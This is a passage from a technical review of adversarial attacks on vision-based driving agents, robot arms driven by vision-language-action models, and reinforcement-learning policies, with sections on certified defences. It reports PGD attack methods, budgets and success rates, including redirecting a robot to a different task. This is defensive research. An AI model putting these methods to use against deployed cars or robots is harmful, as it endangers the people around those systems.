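The other measures can also be misleading. With false objects in every frame and ε = 8, Transfuser's average distance from the lane centre was 0.26 m, compared with 0.23 m without an attack, but it hit five vehicles and ran a red light. With strong strips in every frame, it committed no violations that counted towards its score, but the score was only 0.3 because it got stuck after about 3 m.

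Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which constrains the actions the network proposes. The two agents also differ in other ways, so a stronger test would run Interfuser with this controller switched off. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) examines the role of such modules more broadly. It streams adversarial examples into CARLA to stop or steer cars driven by three other agents.

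Sahu and colleagues also trained a detector that compares overlapping camera views and consecutive frames. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples, but it had been trained on the same three attacks used in the test, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

### Robot arms

ADVLA applies PGD to each new camera frame, one per time step. It minimises the cosine similarity between the perturbed and original image features after OpenVLA has projected them into the space it uses for text. The attacker needs access to the visual encoder and this projection but not to the language model that chooses the actions. Zhang and colleagues ran 500 rollouts on each of the four LIBERO task sets, with a step size of 1/255.

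| Budget | PGD steps | Task failure, random noise | Task failure, ADVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2 | 24.3% | 39.2% |
| 4/255 | 4 | 25.2% | 90.7% |
| 4/255 | 6 | not given | 100% |
| 8/255 | 8 | 23.9% | 100% |

The robot failed 23.5% of tasks without an attack, so random noise made almost no difference. Perturbing only the tenth of the image that received the most attention from the encoder still made the robot fail 100% of tasks with six steps.

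The budget for the six-step result is uncertain. The published update rule limits the size of each step but not their sum. If the code does the same, six steps could move a channel by six levels or more, despite the stated limit of four. This would help explain why failures rose from 90.7% with four steps to 99.8% with five.

A small error rate per step can make failure nearly certain in a long task. If each step had an independent 3% chance of an unrecoverable error, a 100-step task would succeed only about 5% of the time. In the ADVLA tests, the robot also never received a clean frame to correct itself with. But every run that exceeds the time limit counts as a failure, so the failure rate does not distinguish an arm that stops from one that hits something. Comparing open-loop and closed-loop results would also require the errors in individual actions, which Zhang and colleagues do not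 report.

### Attacks on a moving car

Simulated tests usually ignore the time an attack takes. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran PGD on the onboard computer of a small wheeled robot that followed a track at 1–2 m/s. A network predicted a point on the road from each camera image, and the robot steered towards that point. Each of the ten trials had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack, during which PGD ran for ten steps on every third frame.

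PGD increased the processing time by 3,360% and reduced the frame rate by 68.5%, which would cut a normal rate of 30 frames per second to about nine. The average steering deviation was 0.42, compared with 0.27 when a projector cast false lane lines on the track. The slowdown probably does not explain most of PGD's deviation, because delaying or dropping frames reduced the frame rate even more but caused a deviation below 0.1.

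However, the experiment provides little evidence about small perturbations. The stated budget was 1 in the network's normalised units, or about 57 brightness levels. Ten gradient steps of 0.01 could move a channel by only about 6 levels, so most of the perturbation was noise from the random start. The budget in a log excerpt is 0.3, or about 17 levels, but even then the starting noise would usually be larger than what the gradient steps added. Nguyen and colleagues also measured steering relative to the average of a normal run, so correct steering around a bend counts as deviation.

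### Simulators and missing safety layers

The CARLA and robot tests above waited for the model's response at each step, so they left out both the slowdown that Nguyen and colleagues measured and the distance a vehicle travels while its computer is busy. Simulated images also lack some of a real camera's sensor noise, motion blur and lighting changes, which may weaken a perturbation or cause errors themselves. Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by filming real signs, but their simulation reduced the film to a miss rate for each range of distances.

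*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete test setup, a platform that connects CARLA to onboard hardware and real vehicles. The platform has 23 digital attacks, including PGD, and can record when a human driver takes over. The paper gives no attack results.

The tested systems may also lack safety layers that deployed systems would have. Radar-based automatic braking could prevent a collision even if the camera badly misjudged the distance. Limits on a robot arm's force or speed could make a wrong movement less dangerous but would not help the robot finish its task, so the failure rate under ADVLA could stay near 100% while the risk of injury fell.

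## Gradient search over whole trajectories

An attack that treats each camera frame separately maximises the immediate effect, but a perturbation that does little at first can do more harm over the whole run. Suppose that on the first frame of a ten-frame run, an attack can either delay a delivery robot, which loses it 1 point, or turn it into the wrong corridor, which loses it nothing yet. On each later frame, the robot loses 1 point in the right corridor and 3 in the wrong one. Maximising the immediate loss means delaying the robot, which loses it 10 points over the run, while the wrong turn would lose it 27.

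An attack on the whole run solves

max over δ₀, …, δ_{T−1} of J(x₀, …, x_T), with xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(h(xₜ) + δₜ)),

where J measures the damage and the policy π now includes the encoder. Every δₜ has to stay within the perturbation budget. For 200 colour frames of 224 × 224 pixels, the search has about 30 million variables, and each perturbation changes the images that the later ones have to work on.

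### The worst starting state

Searching over the starting state is much easier. In *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022) used PGD to estimate a controller's region of attraction, the set of starting states from which it brings the system back to its target state. They did not perturb the images. The region still matters for image attacks because once an attack pushes the system outside it, the controller will not recover, even if the attack stops immediately.

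With the target state at zero, they solve

max over ‖ξ‖₂ ≤ r of L(ξ) = ‖x_T‖₂², with x₀ = ξ.

If the largest final distance is below a small tolerance, the controller appears to recover from every start within distance r. Repeating the search for different values of r gives an estimate of the largest safe radius.

When the equations of the loop are known, one forward and one backward pass give the gradient. Let F be one step of the closed loop, so that xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ), and let Jₜ be the matrix of its derivatives at xₜ. Then

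p_T = 2x_T, pₜ = Jₜᵀpₜ₊₁, and ∇L(ξ) = p₀.

The vector pₜ gives the rate at which the final loss changes with the state at step t. For example, under the update F(x) = 0.5x + x³, the state returns to zero from any start between −0.707 and 0.707. A start at 0.6 leads to 0.516 and then 0.395. The backward pass begins with p₂ = 0.791, multiplies it by the derivative of F at 0.516 to get p₁ = 1.027, and multiplies that by the derivative at 0.6 to get p₀ = 1.62. Moving the start from 0.6 to 0.601 therefore raises the loss by about 0.0016.

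Instead of PGD's small projected steps, Havens and colleagues mostly used an update that jumps straight to the edge of the ball:

ξ ← r·∇L/‖∇L‖₂.

When the controller can recover from the starting state, the run ends near zero, so longer runs have smaller gradients and ordinary PGD needs many more iterations. The jump uses only the gradient's direction, and in the pendulum tests it converged about equally fast for every run length. For a linear loop, the jump is the same as power iteration, a standard way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most.

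In the backward pass, the gradient for frame t is Bₜᵀpₜ₊₁, where Bₜ holds the derivatives of the next state with respect to that frame's pixels. A per-frame attack replaces pₜ₊₁ with a fixed measure of damage, which ignores how the error later propagates through the loop. In the scalar loop, pₜ₊₁ changes sign at every step when the controller overshoots, which is why the worst errors there alternated in sign.

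However, Jₜ includes the derivative of the camera image with respect to the state, which is unavailable from a real camera and from most simulators. Over a long run, the product of the matrices can also vanish or explode, as it does in defences with long computations.

### Finite differences and their limits

Havens and colleagues avoided the camera's derivative by running the whole loop again from slightly different starts. Entry j of the gradient is approximately

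(L(ξ + ηeⱼ) − L(ξ))/η,

where η is a small number and eⱼ changes only entry j of the state. This takes one run for each entry and one more for the original start. A pendulum has two state variables, its angle and its speed, so one gradient takes three runs, however complicated the encoder is.

The same method is impractical for pixels. The pendulum's controller receives two colour images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 42,336 values, so computing one gradient for a perturbation of a single pair of images would take 42,337 runs. Havens and colleagues themselves say that the method is not useful for attacking observations.

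The first test of the method used a pendulum whose controller reads the state directly. The PGD estimate contained the region that an earlier technique can prove safe for this controller, and had several times its volume. A camera-based controller had a similar true region of attraction and a similar estimate.

The next test was a cart that balances a pole. The estimated radius was 0.181 for a controller that uses the state and 0.283 for one that uses images. For a cart with two linked poles, which is harder to balance, the radii were 0.034 with the state and 0.077 with images.

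These figures do not show that the camera made the controllers safer. In the single-pole case, both estimates included starting states from which the controller failed. Havens and colleagues suggest that the search stopped at a local maximum, or that the finite run and tolerance were a poor test of whether the system truly recovered. As with robust accuracy, the search may miss failures, so the estimated radius tends to be too large. The radius also combines positions, angles and speeds in one number, which makes it hard to interpret physically.

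In an artificial system with a known safe region, the method handled up to 1,000 state variables, and the largest case took less than four hours on a laptop. The method slightly overestimated the safe radius. Havens and colleagues attribute the error to their choice of tolerance, but in this system any state outside the region moves directly away from zero and should fail the test. I think the search more likely missed the worst direction.

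### An attacker that learns to plan

Reinforcement learning can plan attacks without derivatives of the camera or the physics. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined a state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which the attacker shows the policy a different state ŝ from an allowed set B(s) instead of the true state s. The policy acts on ŝ, but the environment transitions from s.

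For a fixed policy, let V(s) be the total future reward under the best possible attack, with rewards t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. It satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[R + γV(s′)],

where R is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state after the policy acts on ŝ. The term γV(s′) covers everything that happens later, including later attacks. In the corridor example, it would make the wrong turn the better choice. Starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to the answer.

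The best attacker solves an ordinary decision problem, in which its action is the false observation and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to solve this problem with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The network outputs a perturbation, which is then clipped to the budget. Training it requires no gradients from the policy, because the policy is part of the attacker's environment.

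The experiments tested the attack on four simulated walking and hopping robots. The policies' input is 11 to 111 numbers describing the robot's body, not images. The table gives the average reward over 50 runs.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest change in action | Value-guided | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
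| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The last three attacks differ in how far they look ahead. The attack on the action maximises the immediate change in that action, much like the per-frame attacks on robots and cars. The value-guided attack picks the action with the worst estimated long-term consequences, but the estimates assume that no further attack follows. The learned attacker accounts for its own later perturbations. It made Ant and HalfCheetah move backwards, while the value-guided attack mostly made them stop. The researchers report the best result from many settings for both the value-guided and learned attacks, which gives them an advantage over the simpler ones.

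A robust encoder would not be enough to stop such attacks. Zhang and colleagues computed the best policy for a small grid without a neural network. An attacker that could only shift the agent's observed position to a neighbouring square still made the agent walk into a trap repeatedly and never reach its goal. A policy that remembered earlier observations almost eliminated the effect. However, the researchers computed this policy against a fixed attacker, so a new attacker might have found another weakness.

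Learning to attack pixels is harder because the attacker has to set a value for every pixel on every frame. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) compared the learned attacker with a new method, PA-AD, on Atari games, giving both the same number of training steps. The learned attacker did not converge to a good attack, while PA-AD found stronger ones. The ranking in the table above may therefore not hold for a camera-based policy unless the attacker gets much more training. Having a learned attacker select only a wrong action to target on each frame, and using PGD to search for the pixel changes that cause it, makes the problem smaller.

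### Training policies to withstand planned attacks

The best policy under attack can be quite different from the best policy without one. In an example with three states and γ = 0.99, Zhang and colleagues found that the best ordinary policy earns 100 without an attack and 0 under the worst attack. Choosing between the two actions at random earns 50 either way, because false observations cannot change what the policy does. Under attack, always choosing the first action earns 100 from two of the states but 0 from the third. No policy does best from every state, so an optimal policy in the usual sense may not exist.

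Attacking the policy during training, as in adversarial training for classifiers, can fail badly. When an attack perturbed half of the training steps, the policy's reward on Hopper, measured without an attack, fell from 3,168 to 174. One likely reason is that the attacks also change which states the policy visits, so a robot that keeps falling over sees few examples of successful hopping.

The 2020 paper instead adds a penalty to the usual training objective, based on a bound. Let D be the largest total variation distance between π(s) and π(ŝ), which is the largest change that a perturbation can cause in the probability of any set of actions. An attack can then reduce the expected reward by at most

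2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²)·R_max·D,

where R_max is the largest reward in a single step. At γ = 0.99, this is about 19,800·R_max·D. Total reward always lies between −100·R_max and 100·R_max, so the bound says something new only if D is below about 0.01. It is a reason to keep actions stable, but gives little guarantee for most policies.

The penalty is computed by searching, at each state the policy visits, for the perturbation that changes the action most, and training reduces that change. The penalty resembles the second term of TRADES, so the search again cannot start from the unperturbed observation. For robots, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the search or replaced it with a computed upper bound on the change. For Atari, where the policy chooses among a few discrete actions, they penalised perturbations that would change the preferred action.

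The Atari policies take pixels as input. The table gives their scores without an attack and under a PGD attack with ten steps per frame and a budget of 1/255.

| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.0 / −21.0 | 34.0 / 0.0 | 1,308 / 56 |
| Attacks on half the frames | 10.1 / −21.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 1,126 / 9 |
| Penalty, search by PGD | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 |
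| Penalty, computed upper limit | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

Pong scores range from −21 to 21, so a change of one brightness level turned a perfect player into one that lost every point. The penalty prevented this almost entirely, and even 50 steps of PGD had no further effect on the policies in the last row. But these attacks choose each frame's perturbation separately, and an attack that plans ahead could do more damage to the policies that PGD can still influence.

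The 2021 paper alternates between training the policy and training an attacker, so that the policy always faces an attacker adapted to its current weaknesses. It also uses a recurrent network to give the policy memory. The next table shows the reward without an attack and under the worst of six kinds of attack, including attacks by newly trained attackers.

| Robot | Ordinary | Penalty | Learned attacker and memory | All three |
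|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The combination did best under attack on all four robots. For HalfCheetah, it also kept far more of the original reward than the penalty alone. Memory without robust training didn't help much, and HalfCheetah still moved backwards under attack. On all four robots, training against a learned attacker without memory gave lower rewards under attack than the penalty did.

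Results in reinforcement learning vary a lot between training runs, so the researchers trained 21 agents for each setting, attacked all of them and reported the one with median robustness. None of these robots used a camera, and training an attacker on pixels would face the convergence problem seen in Atari.

### Refitting a perturbation to the states it causes

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is too large for most of these methods, and its simulator usually has no gradients. An attacker can instead record some runs, fit one perturbation to the recorded images and add it to every frame of a new run. But the perturbation soon takes the robot to states outside the recordings, where the outputs it was fitted to produce may no longer serve the attacker's goal.

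Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, compared two versions of an attack that tries to make a simulated robot complete a different task from the one in its instruction, which is much harder than making it fail. They tested five models at a budget of 8/255. One version used only recorded runs. The other alternated between running the robot under the current perturbation and refitting the perturbation to the states the robot reached.

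| Perturbation | Redirected, layouts used for fitting | Redirected, new layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Fitted to recorded runs | 46.9% | 43.2% |
| Refitted to the states reached | 85.2% | 75.9% |

Refitting helped on all five models. Success on the fitted layouts rose from 11.6% to 56.8% on the model where the recorded runs worked worst, and from 76.4% to 89.6% on the one where they worked best. Extra computation does not explain the gain, since on the one model with published timings, refitting took about 89 minutes per task, including the robot runs, compared with 396 minutes for the recorded version.

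The states have to come from the latest runs. In tests on one model that isolated this step, success on the fitted layouts was 58.4% when each round used only those runs and 36.4% when it also used runs from earlier rounds. An earlier perturbation may have led the robot to places where the current one never takes it.

The choice of which states to focus on also mattered, because a robot that fails to grasp an object cannot place it, however closely its later movements match the target. Focusing the search on the point where a run stalled, while preserving the behaviour that led there, raised success on the same model from 58.4% to 89.2%.

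A low error on recorded images does not reliably predict that an attack will work in a closed loop. In one scene, three perturbations fitted to recorded runs produced actions closer to the target actions on the recorded images than the refitted perturbation did. All three failed when the robot ran, and the refitted one succeeded. A single scene is weak evidence, but the large difference in average success rates supports the same conclusion.

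The advantage was smaller for visible patches, with average success of 53.5% compared with 46.6% on the fitted layouts, and one model became harder to redirect. A trial on a real arm with printed patches gave 8 successes in 15 attempts with refitting and 4 in 15 without, too few attempts to establish a difference. The attack also requires the model's parameters and repeated runs in the same environment, and it can only redirect the robot to a task the model can already perform.

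### Trajectories inside a single decision

Some papers use "trajectory" for something that happens between two camera frames. Three of the five models in the refitting study use flow matching, which generates an action by starting from random numbers and changing them in several small steps:

aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + Δτ·v(aₖ, τₖ, c).

The network v gives the direction of each change, τₖ runs from 0 to 1, and c contains the image, the instruction and the robot's state. The path from a₀ to the final action is a trajectory, but the robot does not move along it.

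Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked this path in π0.5, a flow-matching robot model. Ordinary PGD maximised the change in the final actions. Their version also maximised the change in v at every step of the path, so the intermediate steps guided the search too. Both attacks ran for 40 iterations each time the model planned new actions. The table shows how far they lowered the robot's success rate on the main task.

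| Budget | Final actions only | Final actions and path |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 98 points | 98 points |
| 2/255 | 87 points | 91 points |
| 1/255 | 17 points | 38 points |

The extra signal made the most difference when the budget was small. But on two other tasks at 1/255, neither attack lowered success by more than 5 points, though the attack that used the path still changed the actions more. The study covers one model in simulation, and its significance tests cover the change in actions, not task failure.

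This is still a per-frame attack, because it does not account for which states the robot will reach later. A tester could combine a stronger search within each frame with a search across frames, since the two address different weaknesses.

### Choosing a search for a closed-loop test

The right method depends on what the tester can compute. If the system has few state variables, the tester can use finite differences to find starting states from which the controller fails. If the simulator and renderer both provide gradients, the tester can use a backward pass to optimize pixel perturbations as well. Otherwise, the tester can train an attacker by reinforcement learning or refit a perturbation after each set of runs.

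Comparing a planned attack with a per-frame attack also provides a check like those for gradient masking. The planned attack can use any perturbation the per-frame attack can, so it should do at least as much damage if it is well optimised. If it does less, the planner has not converged, and the per-frame result is the better estimate of the system's weakness.

The tester should run the system again after every change to the perturbation or the policy. As with any universal perturbation, the tester should also include starting layouts that were not used to fit it. For the refitted attack on VLAs, new layouts lowered success by about 9 points.

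## Guarantees for single images and for control loops

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certificates give a lower bound. A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's output for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. The gap between the two bounds consists of images for which the attack found no error and the certification method found no proof, so they may or may not have adversarial examples.

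### Interval bounds

The simplest certificates bound each neuron's value over the whole set of allowed images, one layer at a time. If every entry of δ lies between −1 and 1, in units of ε, then a neuron's input w·δ + b lies between b − ‖w‖₁ and b + ‖w‖₁. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so applying it to both limits gives the limits on the neuron's output. These become the input limits for the next layer.

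Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(δ₁ + δ₂), h₂ = ReLU(δ₁ − δ₂), with margin m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂.

Each neuron's input lies between −2 and 2, so each output lies between 0 and 2. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, which is too low to prove that the label cannot change. The true minimum in the square is 0.5, so the label cannot change. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent and lets both outputs equal 2 at once, while h₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h₂ only at (1, −1). In a deep network, this error can grow with every layer.

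### Linear relaxation with branch and bound

Linear relaxation keeps track of some of these dependencies by bounding each neuron with straight lines. Between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 2)/2, the line that joins its two end points. Adding the bounds for both neurons gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂ + 2)/2 + (δ₁ − δ₂ + 2)/2 = δ₁ + 2.

The two δ₂ terms cancel. The sum is at most 3, so the margin is at least −0.5. This bound is tighter than the interval bound but still doesn't prove that the margin is positive.

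ReLU is linear and needs no approximation when the sign of a neuron's input is fixed, so branch and bound splits the problem into cases by these signs. When δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 0, h₁ is zero and the line for h₂ gives m ≥ 0.5. When δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 0, the bound stays at −0.5, so the method splits this case again by the sign of δ₁ − δ₂. The sum h₁ + h₂ is then either 2δ₁ or δ₁ + δ₂, both of which are at most 2. All three final cases give m ≥ 0.5, which certifies the label.

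Splitting every undecided neuron gives an exact answer, but n neurons can require 2ⁿ cases, which is over a million for 20 neurons. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Networks of that size could be verified exactly only if their training had limited what they could represent. Conservative methods, which sometimes fail to certify a robust image, could handle larger networks, but none had proved feasible for a network large enough to classify ImageNet.

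### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the network's internals altogether. It turns a classifier f into a new classifier g that takes a vote. For each image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every channel, repeats this many times and returns the class that f chose most often. Suppose f chooses the winning class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then gives the same answer under every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

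R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64.

The proof asks which classifier would lose the most votes when a perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise. With two classes, it is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability of choosing the original class falls to

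Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which reaches 50% when ‖δ‖₂ is 0.64. Such a classifier really does fail just beyond R, so the two probabilities alone cannot justify a larger radius. A particular network may still be more robust than its certificate shows.

Noise was a poor test of robustness in earlier sections because it was the same size as the attack. The noise used here is far larger. On a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius.

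The guarantee is also much weaker for ℓ∞ attacks. Changing all 150,528 channels by the same amount gives an ℓ2 norm 388 times that amount, so R = 0.64 covers all ℓ∞ perturbations only up to about 0.4/255. This is less than one brightness level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. But the certificate also covers changes of one level in up to about 26,700 channels, or 18% of the total.

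The table gives the ImageNet results that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019, with each radius also converted to an ℓ∞ budget for a 224 × 224 image.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Unperturbed accuracy | Certified accuracy | ℓ∞ budget covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 2.0/255 |

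For the first row, robust accuracy at a radius of 0.5 must be at least the certified 49% and cannot exceed the 67% accuracy on unperturbed images. An attack could lower that upper limit. For comparison, the existing robust ImageNet network in Wang's 2026 tests kept 58.3% accuracy under attack at 4/255, about twelve times the ℓ∞ budget that the 49% certificate covers. The two networks are seven years apart and the attack may have missed errors, so the gap between 49% and 58.3% does not measure how loose the certificate is.

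More noise certifies a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise, so accuracy on unperturbed images decreases from the top of the table to the bottom. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images can tolerate more noise. For example, averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a quarter. This could allow an ℓ2 radius four times as large as at 56 × 56, but the maximum ℓ2 norm of a perturbation with a fixed ℓ∞ bound also grows fourfold, so the ℓ∞ guarantee would stay the same.

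Sampling also limits the radius, because the method can't compute p_A exactly for a deep network and has to estimate it from noisy copies of the image. If all of 100,000 copies receive the same label, p_A is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is at most about 3.8σ. Certifying the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, whose ℓ2 norm is 6.1, would therefore need σ of about 1.6, which is more than the full brightness range.

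The certificate applies to g, so it doesn't hold if the deployed system calls f once per image to save time. It also covers only perturbations within the ℓ2 radius, which excludes most printed patches. The certificate doesn't require access to the original frame, because if the radius around the frame the system receives is larger than the attacker's budget, the original has the same label.

A controller often needs a distance rather than a label. Cohen and colleagues cite a more general result that applies to any output scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If v is the average output over the noise, a perturbation δ can change Φ⁻¹(v) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ. Suppose a distance estimate ranges from 0 to 100 m and its smoothed value is 30 m, with σ = 0.5. Under a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.1, the smoothed value is guaranteed to stay between 23 and 37 m. At length 0.5, the guaranteed range is 6 to 68 m,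 which would be little help in deciding when to brake.

### Controllers designed for a bounded perception error

A limit on perception error helps only if it holds in every state the system reaches. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) designed controllers that keep the system in the region where the limit applies. The plant is linear and its equations are known. Its state determines the camera image, and a learned map estimates part of the state from that image.

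The proof depends on an assumption about how quickly perception gets worse away from the training data. If the error is at most η₀ at the training states, then within a distance r of them

error ≤ η₀ + S·(distance from the training state).

The controller limits the opposite effect. Let D be how far the system would stray from the training states with perfect perception, and let G be the largest factor by which the loop turns perception errors into deviations of the state. Then

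distance ≤ D + G·(largest error).

Combining the two inequalities gives

largest error ≤ (η₀ + SD)/(1 − SG),

as long as SG is below 1 and the resulting distance is at most r. (The published theorem has η₀ + D in the numerator, but the steps of its proof give η₀ + SD.)

In the one-state loop with a = 1.2, whether the proof works depends on the controller. A gain of 0.9 gave G = 1.29, and a gain of 0.3 gave G = 3. Suppose η₀ = 0.05, S = 0.5, D = 0.1 and r = 1. With a gain of 0.9, SG is 0.64, the error stays below 0.28 and the state stays within 0.46 of the training data. With a gain of 0.3, SG is 1.5 and there is no guarantee. No gain can bring G below 1.2 for this plant, so the guarantee always requires S to be less than 0.83.

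Dean and colleagues proved that for some systems this condition is no stricter than necessary, although such conditions often are. If the controller of such a system violates it, there is an error function with slope S that prevents the system from settling at its target.

S is also hard to establish. The researchers propose sampling states densely around each training point and using the steepest change in error they observe. Like a PGD result, this can miss the worst case. They add a margin for the gaps between samples, but it depends on another smoothness constant that the designer must assume. The number of samples also grows rapidly with the dimension of the state. With ten grid points per dimension, each training point needs 100 samples for two state variables and a million for six.

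Dean and colleagues tested the method on synthetic images of a moving circle and on dashboard images from CARLA, running each setting 200 times. The robust controllers stayed near the training data, while standard controllers drifted away until perception failed. The CARLA vehicle followed simple equations in which the controller set its acceleration directly, so the test left out the tyre and steering behaviour of a real car.

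The theorem as it stands does not cover PGD, because it assumes that each state always produces the same image, while a pixel attack produces many images for one state. According to the paper, many of its results extend to image noise if the resulting perception error is bounded. An image certificate could supply that bound. If an attack can add at most 0.1 to the error in the example, the first controller still works, although the bound on total error doubles to 0.56. If an attack can add 0.2, the guarantee fails because the state might leave the region where the assumption about S holds.

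In *Secure perception-driven control of mobile robots using chaotic encryption*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues explicitly model an attacker who can alter pixels. They prove that a known linear plant remains input-to-state stable, so a limited perception error causes only a limited deviation. But the theorem doesn't derive the perception error from a pixel budget. Its bound also depends on how fast the error changes, so it is weaker against an attack that changes abruptly between frames. The encryption keeps images confidential but doesn't remove the perturbation, which in their model is added before encryption.

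A related approach uses robust barrier functions, which help a controller keep the system in a safe set despite uncertainty about its state. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* uses one in its estimation and control system. This approach again needs a reliable description of how wrong the state estimate can be.

### Certifying the return of a policy

Another option is to certify the return, the total reward of a run, without proving anything about individual actions. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before the policy acts. The attacker has one ℓ2 budget B for the whole run,

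√(‖δ₁‖₂² + … + ‖δ_T‖₂²) ≤ B,

and may spend it all at a critical moment. If the noisy policy reaches a certain return with probability p when nobody attacks it, it still does so under attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For example, a robot that succeeds in 95% of noisy runs would succeed in at least 74% under any attack with B = σ.

The formula is the same as for a single image, but it needed a new proof. An attacker can learn about the noise from the policy's actions and use this information to choose later perturbations. The perturbed observations then no longer follow the simple distribution that the image proof assumes. Kumar and colleagues showed that the bound for an attacker who adapts is no worse than for one who uses the entire budget on one value in the first observation.

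The proof assumes very little about the policy or the environment, but the noise must be new at each step, and p must describe the conditions in which the system will run. The estimate of p used 10,000 runs per setting, which would take a physical robot about a week at one minute per run.

The researchers tested the method on Cartpole, Mountain Car, Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one point. On Cartpole and one-point Pong, the certificate guaranteed a higher average return under any attack than an undefended policy achieved under an actual attack. An attack on the smoothed policies did much less damage than the certificates allowed. The researchers could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak.

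The certified budgets are hard to compare with the usual limit on each frame. The Pong policy receives greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels, and one point takes about 100 frames. Changing every pixel by 1/255 in all 100 frames uses a total budget of about 3.3. To keep B/σ at 1, σ would have to be 3.3, more than three times the brightness range. Yet PGD at 1/255 per frame defeated an ordinary Pong policy.

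The certificate was useless for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side scores 21. The proof allows for environments where one early perturbation ruins all later rewards, but points in Pong are almost independent. An attacker needs a larger total budget to affect more points, while the noise the policy can tolerate stays the same.

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead gives the attacker an ℓ2 budget ε at each of H steps. One of its certificates applies the smoothing radius to each state, using rescaled action values in place of class probabilities. The policy's action cannot change within that radius. In Pong, the radius rose and fell periodically during the game, so some moments were much easier to attack than others.

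A second certificate covers the return of a policy that adds noise to its observations. The p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least as high as the percentile

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

of the return without an attack. With H = 500, σ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the median return under attack is at least the 13th percentile of the ordinary return. Wu and colleagues say that their proof does not cover an attacker who adapts during the run. The theorem by Kumar and colleagues seems to fill this gap, because a budget of ε per step implies a total of at most ε√H and leads to the same formula.

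The third certificate gives an absolute minimum return. To compute it, an algorithm finds every action the attacker could force at each state and follows all the resulting runs in a search tree. This works only for a fixed starting state in a deterministic environment. If the attacker could force either of two actions at 20 separate steps, the tree could have over a million branches. The researchers searched 200 steps of each Atari game but only 10 steps of CartPole and of a highway-driving task.

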